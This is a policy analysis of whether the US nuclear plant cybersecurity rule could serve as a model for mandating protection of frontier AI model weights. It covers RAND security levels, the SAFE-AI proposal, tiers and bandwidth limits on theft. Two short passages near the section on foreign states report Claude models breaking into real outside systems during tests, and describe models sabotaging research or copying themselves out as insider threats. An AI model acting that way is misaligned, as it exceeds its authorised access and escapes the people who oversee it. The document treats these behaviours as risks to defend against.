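# The US nuclear plant cybersecurity rule as a model for securing AI developers

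## What the nuclear rule requires

In 2009 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses civilian reactors, issued a cybersecurity rule for nuclear power plants, 10 CFR 73.54. The rule requires a plant's operator to protect the computers that safety and security depend on, and to get the NRC's approval for its plan to do so. Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) also hold digital assets that could do harm in the wrong hands. Should the law similarly require them to secure their models?

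The main asset to protect is a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Anyone who copies them can run the model. RAND (2024), a nonprofit US research organisation, studied how to protect the weights of frontier models, those at or near the highest level of capability of their time. A company that builds such models is a frontier developer. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with an estimated half a cent or less to produce roughly 750 words with a finished model. A thief avoids nearly all of the training cost, as well as any restrictions and monitoring the developer places on its customers. RAND therefore treated theft as a possible threat to national security as well as a commercial loss. By 2024, at least one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked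 and could not be recovered.

RAND's scale for protecting AI model weights has five security levels, each defined by the attackers that a developer's defences could probably stop. SL1 is enough against amateurs, SL2 against professionals looking for easy targets, and SL3 against criminal syndicates and insiders. SL4 should hold against ordinary operations by leading state agencies, and SL5 against the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The NRC similarly describes an attacker and requires every plant to defend against it.

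### Origins

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2022), a draft guide for plant operators, begins its short history of the rule with the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001. In February 2002 the agency ordered plants to address certain cyber vulnerabilities, including modem access. A second order, in April 2003, revised the design basis threat, the agency's description of the attacker a plant must be able to withstand, and added characteristics of a cyber attack to it. The substance of both orders remains secret.

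In October 2006 the NRC proposed putting requirements like these into permanent regulation and adding several that the orders had lacked. At that stage, cybersecurity was one paragraph in the regulation on physical protection, which deals with guards, barriers and alarms. Some commenters objected to placing it there because guards do not run computer defences.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gave cybersecurity its own section in the final rule of March 2009. According to *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (2009), the notice that announced the rule, the agency did this because cybersecurity requires technical expertise that security officers need not have, and because a separate section would be easier to extend to other types of facility through later rules. So the NRC meant the section to be reused elsewhere, though presumably only at facilities it regulates. It still kept cybersecurity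 within each plant's physical protection programme, because both defend the same equipment against people who want to damage it.

### The attacker a plant must withstand

The rule, *Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks* in the Code of Federal Regulations, has fewer than a thousand words, in paragraphs (a) to (h). This section describes the text in force in July 2026.

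Paragraph (a) sets the goal. A licensee, meaning a company licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to operate a plant, must provide "high assurance" of adequate protection against cyber attacks up to and including the design basis threat. In its 2022 draft guide, the NRC treated "high assurance" as equivalent to the milder-sounding "reasonable assurance", in line with the commissioners' policy, and neither phrase has a numerical threshold.

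The design basis threat has been part of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulations since 1979, according to the agency's *Frequently Asked Questions About NRC's Design Basis Threat Final Rule*. The public version, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose and scope*, describes the physical attackers as trained people willing to die, with inside help, automatic weapons, explosives, and vehicle bombs that may come by land or water, but describes the cyber threat only as "A cyber attack".

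The NRC added those words in 2007, after Congress had directed it to consider cyber threats. As the agency explained in *Design Basis Threat* (2007), it keeps the specifics of the attacker in separate documents, which are open only to cleared people who need them. To keep up with changing threats, it can revise these documents after its regular threat reviews without amending the regulation, provided that the changes stay within the published wording. Because the documents are restricted, an outsider cannot tell how skilled a hacker a plant must be able to stop, or whether the hackers of a foreign state count, whereas RAND's levels are public.

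### Which computers count

Paragraph (a)(1) covers systems and networks associated with four groups of functions:

- safety, including functions that are important to safety without being strictly safety-related;
- security;
- emergency preparedness, including communications with people outside the plant;
- support systems whose compromise would harm any of the above.

Paragraph (a)(2) requires plants to protect against attacks that would damage the integrity or confidentiality of data or software, deny access to systems or data, or disrupt the operation of equipment. Stealing model weights would breach confidentiality, but at a reactor the greater danger is usually that a system stops working or does the wrong thing.

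Paragraph (b) requires the licensee itself to analyse its systems, identify the assets that need protection under these terms, and set up a cybersecurity programme for them. NRC guidance calls each of these a critical digital asset, meaning a digital device or system whose compromise could harm the plant's safety, security or emergency functions.

A separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulation requires plants to be able to record security camera images, and one commenter on the 2006 proposal asked how the cyber rule would apply to the video recorder, which is a computer. The NRC replied that the rule did not automatically cover the recorder, but that it might be in scope if the plant's own analysis found that an attack on it could cause one of the harms in paragraph (a)(2).

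The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Facilities* (2010), better known as Regulatory Guide 5.71, sets out a method for that analysis. In outline, a plant applying it to the recorder would note that the recorder belongs to a security system, then assume the worst case, in which an attacker controls the recorder and no existing safeguard limits the damage. If guards rely on the images to judge whether an alarm is real, security suffers and the recorder is a critical digital asset. If nobody relies on them, the recorder could still qualify, because its network connection might give an attacker a path to something more important. Cutting the connection would not by itself exempt the recorder, since someone could bring in malicious code on a thumb drive.

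Two plants could therefore reach different answers about the same model of recorder. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has never issued a list of devices that would remove the uncertainty. It defended that choice in *Protection of Digital Computer and Communication Systems and Networks* (2021), a notice refusing an industry request to narrow the rule's scope. It argued that even a fax machine or a radio needs a judgement specific to its site.

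### The programme and the plan

Once a plant has identified what it must protect, paragraph (c) requires security controls and "defense-in-depth", which means several layers of protection arranged so that the failure of one does not give an attacker access to the asset. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2009 notice set six conditions for this design. The plant must be able to detect and contain an intruder within each layer, and each layer must be protected from its neighbours. The barriers between layers must use different technologies, so that one flaw does not let an attacker through all of them. Together, the barriers must slow an attacker long enough for staff to carry out a prepared response. No single failure may defeat the whole design, and the plant must be able to recover after an attack.

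Paragraph (d) requires the licensee to manage its cyber risks and to give employees and contractors the training their duties require. The licensee must also evaluate any modification to a protected asset before making it, so that a routine upgrade does not give attackers a new way in. A 2015 amendment added a duty to notify the NRC of certain cyber events.

Paragraph (e) requires licensees to set all of this out in a cyber security plan. Operators of existing plants had to submit theirs, with a proposed timetable, by November 23, 2009. The plan must account for site conditions and describe how the licensee will detect and respond to attacks in good time, limit the consequences, fix the exploited weaknesses, and restore the affected systems. One commenter wanted a detection deadline measured in minutes. The NRC shared the concern but set no time limit, requiring only that the programme detect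 an attack soon enough to prevent harm to the protected systems. This is typical of a performance-based rule, which sets the required result and lets the regulated company choose the method.

The cybersecurity plan becomes a condition of the operating licence, and the licensee needs the NRC's approval before making a change that would weaken it. Wilful violations of the rule can bring criminal penalties. The NRC has written of plant security plans in general that if it approves one with a defect, the licensee must still comply with the regulation.

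Under paragraph (f), a licensee must have written policies and procedures for carrying out the plan. It need not submit them, or the technical analysis behind them, for the NRC's approval, but NRC inspectors can examine them. For example, the plant would keep its decision about the video recorder on file, and the NRC would see it only if an inspector asked for it. Paragraph (g) requires periodic reviews of the programme. Paragraph (h) requires the licensee to keep its records until the NRC terminates the licence, and superseded versions for at least three years.

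This split between approval and inspection may be one of the more useful parts of the rule for an AI law. A regulator could hold a developer to a binding plan without collecting a full technical account of its defences, which attackers would want to steal.

### From a short rule to detailed controls

The rule does not mention passwords, firewalls or software updates. Plants found that level of detail in two documents published in January 2010, one from the regulator and one from the industry.

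Regulatory Guide 5.71 is not binding. It describes one approach that Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff will accept, and a licensee may use another that satisfies the rule. The NRC adapted the guide's controls from two catalogues by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), starting from the set that NIST recommends for systems whose failure would have a high impact. The NIST standards contain more than 100 controls in 18 families. They include technical controls, such as access restrictions enforced by software; operational controls, such as training and the handling of storage media; and management controls, such as those on purchasing.

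Plants carry out the instruction in paragraph (c)(1) to "implement security controls" through specific tasks. To control access to a critical digital asset, for example, the plant decides who may use it and what each person may do on it, removes unneeded services, disables accounts after a set period of inactivity, and audits the asset at least once a year. A team with expertise in computing, plant operations and physical security oversees the work, and cost is not supposed to constrain its findings. Team members walk through the plant and trace each device's connections to their end points, looking for any that the drawings omit.

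For each technical control on a device, the plant can adopt the control, substitute something at least as protective, or show by analysis that the route of attack it would block does not exist. The plant should leave out any control that would interfere with the device's function, for instance by slowing a safety system's response, and address the remaining weakness another way.

The guide also includes a model of the whole plant network, with five concentric levels that correspond loosely to the site's physical zones, from the vital area out to public space. Devices for safety and security belong at Level 4, the innermost. Data may flow only outward from Level 4 to Level 3 and from Level 3 to Level 2, and no device at a lower level may open a connection to a higher one. A data diode, which is hardware that passes data in only one direction, can enforce this. An engineer in an outer level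 can then read a pump's temperature, but an attacker who has taken over the engineer's computer cannot use that link to send the pump a command. Where feasible, the NRC preferred that critical devices have no digital connection at all.

One-way links of this kind protect against sabotage from outside. They would do little against the theft of model weights if copied without change, because they still let data flow out of the plant, and a thief needs to move the weights out. Isolation is also harder for an AI developer than for a plant, because customers expect to reach its models online at any hour. RAND counted this among the main constraints on cutting the models off from other networks.

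The industry's document is *Cyber Security Plan for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2010), or NEI 08-09, from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the US nuclear industry's trade association. Staff from utilities such as Exelon and Duke Energy helped prepare it with guidance from the NRC. It contains a complete cyber security plan, with brackets where a licensee inserts its site name and network design. The instructions advise licensees to avoid other changes to the template. The document also includes a glossary, lists of controls, a model application letter and a model timetable.

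NEI 08-09, the Nuclear Energy Institute's template, draws on the same NIST catalogues as the NRC's Regulatory Guide 5.71 but is looser in at least two places. The guide lets plants substitute or rule out only technical controls, and its method has them implement all the operational and management ones. The template lets them substitute or rule out any control. The guide's model prohibits connections that start at a lower network level and reach toward a critical device, while the template lets a plant either eliminate them or leave them "severely restricted", as long as it describes the safeguards that justify this.

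Each licensee could legally design its own method of compliance, but a ready-made plan prepared with the regulator's help gave operators a strong reason to submit much the same text as one another. Much of the rule's practical detail therefore came from the companies it regulates.

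## The case for a similar mandate on AI developers

### Why the market may supply too little security

Frontier developers already have a commercial reason to guard their weights. The argument for a mandate is that the public has even more to lose. If criminals use a stolen model to help design a biological weapon or break into hospital networks, most of the losses fall on people who have no say in the developer's security budget. Economists call such losses externalities.

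An externality can lead a developer to spend too little on security even when it reasons correctly about its own losses. In an invented example, a security programme costs $300 million and lowers the chance of theft by ten percentage points. If a theft would cost the developer $2 billion, the programme saves the company $200 million on average, so rejecting it makes financial sense. If the same theft would also cost outsiders $8 billion, the programme saves the developer and outsiders a combined $1 billion on average, more than three times its cost.

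Competition makes developers less willing to adopt strict security. Limiting who can access the weights and which machines can hold them slows research, and a developer that accepts the delay alone may fall behind. A later RAND study, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), argued that developers may hold back on security if they believe their rivals are doing the same. It cited former employees who had described a lax approach, driven by a wish not to slow down. A mandate covering every US developer would remove much of this disadvantage, though it would not slow a competitor in China.

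Several developers have published security commitments and have the money and skill to keep them. But the commitments are voluntary, and they differ on when a model needs stronger protection and what that protection should be. A more serious difficulty for the case for a mandate is that the size of the harm has to be forecast. Electricity regulators could point to blackouts, but there is little precedent for a security lapse at an AI company doing great damage to society. Mitch and colleagues therefore advise that strict government rules may be justified if policymakers expect catastrophic harm, and lighter arrangements if they expect something milder. The case for a mandate requires the expected harm to outsiders to be large, though theft need not be likely.

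### Lessons from other industries

Mitch and colleagues compared existing security regimes to see how the United States had handled underinvestment elsewhere. They count seven regimes in their text but list eight in one table, covering chemical plants, the electric grid, nuclear power, classified contracts, other sensitive defence information, cloud services used by federal agencies, health records and payment cards. They also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity between January and March 2025. Few worked at AI developers at the time, and some federal experts were reluctant to take part during the change of administration.

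The study identified four elements that a working regime needs:

- a lead body with enough legal authority, staff and expertise;
- clear security requirements;
- a way to verify compliance;
- penalties or other means of enforcement.

Regimes that lacked one of these tended to have gaps. For example, before Congress gave it enforcement powers in 2005, the electric grid's industry body could not compel utilities to follow its standards, and some did not fully comply. At the federal health department, the number of staff investigating breaches of health privacy rules fell by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023, while incidents and complaints rose substantially.

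The most useful evidence for AI policy concerns self-attestation, in which a company vouches for its own compliance. The health department relied mainly on self-assessments in the early years of its privacy rules. When it began auditing a sample of organisations on its own initiative, it found widespread noncompliance, and many of the organisations lacked basic safeguards for electronic records. The Defense Department likewise let contractors attest to their own cybersecurity. Audits of a sample in 2019 found that contractors had not consistently applied the required controls, and some lacked multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. The department now requires many contractors to pass an independent assessment.

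AI developers' voluntary commitments have the same weakness wherever no outsider checks them. That weakness is a good argument for inspection, but it does not show which rules inspectors should enforce. Mitch and colleagues could not say which regimes produced the strongest security, because too little data on the regulated companies' performance is public.

The study treats NRC regulation as a whole, noting the agency's inspections, published enforcement actions and power to suspend or revoke a licence. It never mentions the nuclear cyber rule, 10 CFR 73.54, even in its references. It therefore lends some support to the NRC's general approach but offers no evidence on whether the cyber rule works.

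### SAFE-AI

From these comparisons, Mitch and colleagues developed an illustrative design called SAFE-AI. It is the strictest of their four options, and they did not endorse it over the others. Under it, Congress would pass a law requiring developers of high-risk general-purpose models to protect them against theft, misuse and compromise. A restructured Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, would become the regulator. A five-member board, appointed by the President and confirmed by the Senate, would oversee major decisions.

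The developer would first register its models and report how many arithmetic operations it had used to train them. That number would determine the developer's tier.

| Tier | Training operations | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (high risk) | More than 10^26 | Security plan covering baseline controls and protection against state attackers; regular audits; government penetration tests; continuous reporting |
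| 2 (medium risk) | 10^23 to 10^26 | Security plan covering baseline controls; yearly audits |
| 3 (low risk) | Less than 10^23 | Registration; baseline controls; self-certification |

The baseline would require specific controls at roughly SL3. For Tier 1, the regulator would add performance-based standards, such as preventing sophisticated state attackers from reaching, copying or altering the weights. These standards would aim for SL3 to SL4, so even Tier 1 would not guarantee protection against the most capable states' top-priority operations.

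Developers in Tiers 1 and 2 would assess their own weaknesses and write a security plan, which the regulator would review. Inspectors would then visit sites, interview staff and compare the plan with actual practice. Teams from the National Security Agency or the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency could carry out the penetration tests, in which they would try to break into developers' systems. Developers would have to report significant incidents within 72 hours of discovering them, and submit regular network scans and quarterly summaries of lesser incidents. Employees could report violations confidentially and would be protected against retaliation.

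A developer that failed an audit would typically receive a corrective plan first, with perhaps 30 days to fix a critical failure and 90 days for a moderate one. If it missed the deadline, fines could run from $100,000 for a documentation gap to $10 million or more for a systemic failure, plus a daily charge of perhaps $5 million. At those rates, a critical violation left open for 30 days would cost $160 million. Total fines could be capped at a share of annual revenue, such as 2 percent, which would reduce the $160 million for any company with revenue below $8 billion. The regulator could also name the developer publicly, or halt training or deployment until it had fixed the problem.

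SAFE-AI and the nuclear rule both rely on a written plan, government review and later inspection. SAFE-AI adds government hackers, which the text of 73.54 does not mention. But it also allows some of the self-attestation that failed in health care and defence. Tier 3 developers would certify their own compliance, and developers in every tier would supply the compute figures that determine how closely the regulator watches them.

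### What should trigger the duty

The top tier may already miss many of the models it is meant for. Anthropic's chief science officer reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations, and in many cases considerably less. Anthropic staff clarified that this figure includes reinforcement learning, the stage of training that follows initial training on text, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

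Under SAFE-AI's example thresholds, those models would fall into Tier 2. Their developer would need baseline controls and a yearly audit, but would not have to meet the standard for defending against state attackers or undergo government penetration tests.

Two points partly answer this objection. The word "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more, as another forum member pointed out in reply to backslashN. SAFE-AI also assigns developers to tiers based on their models, so a single model above the threshold might bring the whole company into Tier 1. But a rival with no such model would stay in Tier 2 however capable its models were. SAFE-AI's board could lower the threshold, but it would probably have to keep doing so as better training methods produced equally capable models with less computation.

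One possible replacement for compute is pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on loss, but to pace AI development rather than to secure weights. Kaplan cautioned that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which teaches models skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. A thief may want a model for those skills, so loss alone would be a poor guide to how well a developer should guard it.

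Another option is to classify models by what they can do. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, calls for federal agencies to set hazard levels modelled on those for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and each would have its own safeguards. This would tie security to the damage a stolen model could do, which is the reason for having a mandate. But someone has to test each model first, and it could be stolen before the results are in. In 2024, RAND described the assessment of large-scale risks from models as a nascent field. It suggested applying strong protection by default to potentially risky models that nobody has yet assessed.

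A law could also base its threshold directly on harm. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* describes a bill that would apply when 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage are at stake. That bill concerns the government's power to stop a model, and applying its threshold to weight security would again require forecasting what the model might do.

The duty could instead depend on the company. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic offered these measures to inform the public, and turning them into legal thresholds would take more work. But such thresholds could cover a developer whose most dangerous model is unreleased.

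The nuclear rule avoids much of this difficulty by separating who is covered from what must be protected. It covers every licensed power plant, but which of a plant's computers need protection depends on the consequences of an attack. An AI law could similarly set a low compute threshold for registration and base each model's security requirements on capability tests, with the strictest level as the default until the results are in. Kaplan's figures would pose little problem for that arrangement, since SAFE-AI's lower threshold of 10^23 operations is a thousand times below its upper one.

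### The nuclear rule rewritten for a developer

The table below adapts each paragraph of the rule in the Code of Federal Regulations to a frontier developer. The new wording is illustrative.

| Paragraph of 73.54 | Version for a frontier developer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Opening: licensees submit a plan and timetable | Registered developers submit a plan and timetable for approval | Fails as written, because no AI licence exists |
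| (a) High assurance against cyber attacks, up to the design basis threat | High assurance against theft, copying or alteration of model weights, up to an attacker the regulator describes | New wording |
| (a)(1) Safety, security, emergency and support functions | Every copy of the weights, the systems that store, move or run them, and any system that could open a way to them | Security and support carry over; safety and emergency functions fail |
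| (a)(2) Integrity, confidentiality, access and operation | The same harms, but the developer may shut systems down to stop a theft | Mostly carries over |
| (b) Analyse systems, identify assets, run a programme within physical protection | Analyse systems, keep a register of every copy, and include physical security in the programme | (1) and (2) carry over; (3) fails |
| (c) Controls, defence in depth, mitigation, preserved functions | Controls in several layers that detect a theft and stop it before a usable copy gets out | (1) carries over; (2) and (3) need new wording; (4) fails |
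| (d) Training, risk management, review of changes, notification | The same, with a review of any change that opens a new route to the weights and a 72-hour reporting deadline | Mostly carries over |
| (e) A plan that reflects the site and covers response and recovery | A plan for every location, including other companies' data centres, with steps to take if a copy escapes | New wording on recovery |
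| (f) Written procedures, open to inspection | The same | Carries over |
| (g) Periodic review under the physical security rules | Periodic review at an interval set in the AI law | Carries over with a new cross-reference |
| (h) Records kept until the licence ends | Records kept until the developer deletes or publishes the weights | New wording |

The rule's requirements for running a cybersecurity programme transfer easily to AI developers, who can train staff, manage risks, write procedures and open them to inspectors much as a nuclear plant does.

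The nuclear rule fits AI developers least well in paragraph (c)(4), which requires a plant to ensure that attacks do not harm the functions of its protected assets. Copying a model's weights leaves the original working, so a developer could have its weights stolen, keep serving customers and still comply with that clause. Recovery has a similar problem, because a clean backup can restore a plant's damaged controller but cannot retrieve weights that thieves have already copied and passed on.

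The word "attack" might not cover an employee who copies the weights using a valid password, so the rewritten paragraph (a) refers to theft and copying. The paragraph could also define the attacker by one of the public security levels, so that outsiders would know what standard a developer had to meet.

Paragraph (a)(1) also needs a tightly defined scope, because the NRC and the nuclear industry have long disputed how many assets the rule should cover. A developer's list would start with one kind of file but could grow quickly, since copies may exist on training machines, in backups and in rented data centres. An AI law also needs an exemption with no nuclear counterpart, for models whose weights the developer has deliberately published. As RAND pointed out, guarding particular copies then serves no purpose.

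### Keeping a system working and keeping a file secret

A nuclear plant keeps its systems working mainly by blocking harmful incoming data. An AI developer must also keep the model's weights, a very large file, from leaving its network while the model sends answers to customers all day.

Large AI models take a long time to copy over a slow connection. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Copying it takes about 44 hours at 100 megabits a second and about 185 days at 1 megabit a second. A strict limit on outgoing data therefore gives defenders time to notice a theft and cut the connection.

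However, the limit has to apply to the whole system. If a thief controlled 100 servers, each restricted to 1 megabit a second, and took a different piece of the file from each, the theft would again take 44 hours. Storing each parameter in half a byte would reduce that to 11 hours, though the model would lose some quality. A fast internal link can also undo the protection, because at 10 gigabits a second the full file moves in under half an hour.

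The NRC requires only that plants detect attacks soon enough to prevent harm. For an AI developer, a regulator could roughly calculate that limit as the time needed to copy out a usable model at the fastest speed the network allows. SAFE-AI's 72-hour reporting deadline would not ensure detection in time, since it starts only when the developer discovers the incident and is longer than the 44-hour theft. It would still help the government respond and warn other developers.

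Developers can also reduce the number of people and programs able to read a model's weights. RAND observed that most uses of a model do not require free access to the full weights. Customers and most employees can query the model through an interface that never exposes them. Software behind the interface can watch for attempts to extract the weights and slow outgoing traffic when it detects one. Hardware can enforce the limit on traffic more securely, because an intruder who controls the software cannot simply turn it off.

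AI developers could not simply copy these measures from the nuclear industry's detailed controls. Mitch and colleagues compared 126 of RAND's recommended measures for model weights with several existing standards, including the current edition of a NIST catalogue that the NRC drew on for plants. They found no explicit standards for several of the measures, including monitoring interactions with weights, and reported that existing standards also do not cover limits on outgoing data. They recommended pilot programmes to test such limits in real conditions, and interim guidelines for developers until formal standards are ready.

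## The case against copying the rule, and the lighter alternatives

### Foreign states as attackers

The obvious objection to copying the nuclear rule is that it was designed for a different adversary. A country that lacks the computing power to train a leading AI model has a strong reason to steal one. FBI officials have warned that China and other states are actively targeting US AI firms, according to *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

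Reactor operators have an exemption for some attacks by foreign states. NRC's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (10 CFR 50.13) does not require applicants for a reactor licence to provide measures specifically to protect against attacks or sabotage by an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or anyone else. A matching section, NRC's *Attacks and destructive acts*, gives the same exemption to plants licensed under a separate procedure.

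Neither section refers to computers. The exemption dates from 1967, when there were fears that Cuba might attack plants in Florida. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission explained in 2007 that the exemption was mainly meant to clarify that private owners were not responsible for stopping attacks that typically only a foreign military could carry out. The wording might cover hackers working for a foreign intelligence service, but it does not settle whether a peacetime intrusion makes their government an "enemy".

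The exemption probably matters less than it seems, because the NRC defines the design basis threat by what attackers can do. A plant must be ready for any attack within those capabilities, whoever orders it. Industry commenters argued in the 2007 rulemaking that any stronger threat would conflict with 50.13. The agency disagreed and said it was not focusing on the attackers' identity, sponsorship or nationality.

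More importantly, the NRC capped the assumed attacker's capabilities at those of the largest adversary that a private security force could reasonably be expected to defend against. People submitted about 820 comments asking the agency to consider shielding plants from aircraft with steel beams and cables, or similar barriers. It refused and left active defence against aircraft to the military and other federal bodies, though it had ordered plants to prepare to limit the damage from a crash.

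In June 2026 the NRC proposed loosening its security rules, but the proposal keeps plants' duty to protect against cyber attacks up to the design basis threat, with no exception for state hackers (NRC, 2026). Another passage describes the threat more narrowly, referring to the design basis threat's "focus on threats posed by non-state actors". That passage concerns safeguards information, which is sensitive but unclassified detail about plant security. Plants may currently store this information only on standalone computers, and the NRC wants to let staff view it over a network.

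So the public texts do not excuse a plant from stopping hackers merely because a foreign state employs them. But the phrase should worry anyone who wants to copy the nuclear approach, because the NRC used it to justify lighter protection for secret information, and protecting secrets is an AI developer's main problem.

An AI law could borrow the NRC's method but assume an attacker with the abilities of a state. A company could not reasonably resist some of those abilities alone, and no government force obviously defends company networks the way the air force defends against attacks from the air. A mandate aimed at state attackers would therefore need to include government help. The CSIS analysis recommends designating frontier AI companies as critical infrastructure, which would give them federal threat intelligence and rapid incident response. The NRC's experience suggests that the law need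 not precisely divide responsibility between companies and the government. When commenters asked for a clear boundary between the plant's responsibilities and the government's, the agency replied that one was neither possible nor desirable, and that it preferred the two to plan their response together.

The nuclear threat description also includes help from insiders, but only human ones. At an AI developer, the model itself can act inside the protected network. Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that Claude models had broken into real outside systems in four incidents during security tests, after a misconfiguration left the test environments connected to the internet. The company found no sign that the models had goals beyond their assigned exercises. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) treats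 a model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out as a distinct kind of insider threat. A developer's version of the design basis threat would need to include this kind of insider.

### No licence to suspend

The NRC can stop a plant from operating by suspending its licence. No US developer needs a licence to train or sell an AI model, so a copy of 10 CFR 73.54 would lack that sanction. Mitch and colleagues acknowledged that enforcement tools may be hard to find in a still largely unregulated industry.

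Congress could create other penalties, such as SAFE-AI's fines and its power to halt training. Regulators also seldom use their heaviest sanctions. In the regimes that Mitch and colleagues studied, most regulators seemed to punish only serious, repeated or wilfully negligent violations, and they typically gave companies a chance to fix the problem first. The threat of closure may still make companies more willing to fix problems, but that effect is hard to measure.

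A licence requirement also means that a nuclear plant needs the regulator's approval before it operates. An AI developer can train a model worth stealing before any official has looked at the developer's defences. Congress could close that gap by requiring developers to have a security plan approved before they start a large training run. But that would amount to a licence for training, and its supporters would have to defend it as one.

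Halting a developer's work would not remove the danger either, because its trained weights would still exist. Similarly, a closed reactor leaves behind spent fuel, and the NRC has security rules for the sites that store it. An order to stop training or selling a model would need to keep the duty to guard the weights in force.

A less visible difference is how the law treats cost. The NRC may not consider economic factors when it decides what level of protection is adequate, as the agency acknowledged in 2007, citing a 1987 appeals court decision. It may weigh cost when choosing among ways to reach that level. Copying the text of the cyber rule would not give an AI regulator the same insulation from arguments about expense, which only Congress could provide.

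### Standards that fall behind

A security regulator can fall behind even in an industry that changes slowly. *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2020), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined the Department of Homeland Security's oversight of cybersecurity at about 3,300 high-risk chemical facilities. The department had gone more than ten years without updating its guidance on meeting its security standards for these facilities, and had no routine process for checking whether the cybersecurity part was current. It also did not systematically track its inspectors' cybersecurity training or skills.

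The department's cybersecurity agency later adopted a process with quarterly updates, longer-term reviews and immediate alerts about new threats. The programme's legal authority expired in July 2023, and GAO closed its five other recommendations because they were no longer valid.

Much of the guidance for AI has yet to be written. In 2025, Mitch and colleagues described the industry's security standards as underdeveloped and said companies were drawing on a patchwork of sources. They noted that NIST and the International Organization for Standardization were reportedly working on AI standards.

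The most ambitious draft so far is the SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues, which adapts NIST's general catalogue of security controls to AI data centres. Version 0.1, as updated in June 2026, has 43 controls. The Institute for Security and Technology, the US nonprofit whose staff lead the work, says on its page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that the project also plans a roadmap and working prototypes of new security measures.

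A developer could reasonably object to a binding rule while the best available standard is at version 0.1. But by the draft's reasoning, a company that waits for finished standards may meanwhile build data centres that cannot meet them. The draft concentrates on facilities, hardware and staff because these need years of planning. The target is SL5 protection by 2028 or 2029, and the task force wants developers to be able to reach that level within six months of deciding to.

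Attackers are also advancing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reported that Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a test of whether AI agents can find and exploit software weaknesses on their own. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo called for a national effort to reach that level and warned that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers with few resources.

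A performance-based rule handles changing threats better than a checklist does. If the law requires a developer to stop criminal syndicates, and AI tools make those syndicates more skilled, the developer must improve its defences even though the law has not changed. Someone still has to write guidance that turns this duty into measures staff can carry out and inspectors can check, and for chemical plants that guidance became outdated. An AI law could set a deadline for reviewing the guidance, and should avoid an expiry date that lets the whole programme lapse by default.

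The pace of change inside the companies is harder to accommodate. A developer may change the software on its training machines many times a day, and reviewing each change in advance, as a nuclear plant must, would slow its research considerably. Reviewing only the changes that could open a new route to the weights would reduce the delay, but engineers would first have to identify them.

### RAND's three lighter options

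Mitch and colleagues offered three alternatives to a government mandate and used their own judgement to rate all four approaches on security, compliance and burden. In the last column, "high" means the option places little burden on industry.

| Approach | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Minimises burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government mandate (SAFE-AI) | High | High | Low |
| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
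| Industry certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Self-regulation with government collaboration | Low | Low | High |

Under authorisation for federal use, a developer would have to meet security standards before federal agencies could use its models. The government could extend FedRAMP, its existing programme for approving cloud services. Requirements would be stricter for more sensitive data, and an independent assessor would check whether the developer met them. A developer that fell short could lose its authorisation.

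This option would work without a licence, because the government can always decide what it buys. It would rely on White House budget office policy and procurement rules, so Congress would not have to create a regulator first. A small company could also avoid the cost by staying out of federal work. That matters because many businesses, particularly start-ups with fewer than 50 employees, report that security rules for defence work are a significant barrier to entry.

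The authorisation's designers would have to decide carefully which systems to cover. Mitch and colleagues pointed out that developers can already supply models to agencies through approved cloud services without applying the full set of controls to their own development environments. A thief could ignore the well-guarded government copy and take the weights from the developer. To prevent that, the authorisation would have to cover every place where the developer keeps the weights.

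Under industry certification, a consortium of developers would set the standards. Outside auditors would check each member, and the consortium would publish a register of certified companies and could remove those that failed. The best argument for this approach is that the people who run AI systems know which controls are practical. They may also follow rules they helped write more willingly than imposed ones, and because there are few frontier developers, the standards could fit their work closely. But a company that disliked a demanding standard could leave with some harm to its reputation, so the consortium would be tempted to keep the standards easy.

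The lightest option is to let each developer choose its own security, with government support. Agencies could help develop standards, share intelligence about attackers, and give developers access to government penetration testing and staff vetting. This support addresses state attackers more directly than a fine would, since a fine gives a company no information about how a foreign intelligence service operates. But Congress could offer the same help alongside a mandate.

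All three options are voluntary, a weakness that the ratings only partly reflect. A thief needs only one copy of one good model, so a developer that declines to take part may matter more than those that join. Voluntary coverage may be enough to protect the government's own use of AI, but it is much weaker as a way to keep dangerous models away from hostile states, unless every developer with a model worth stealing happens to join.

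### What the law already requires

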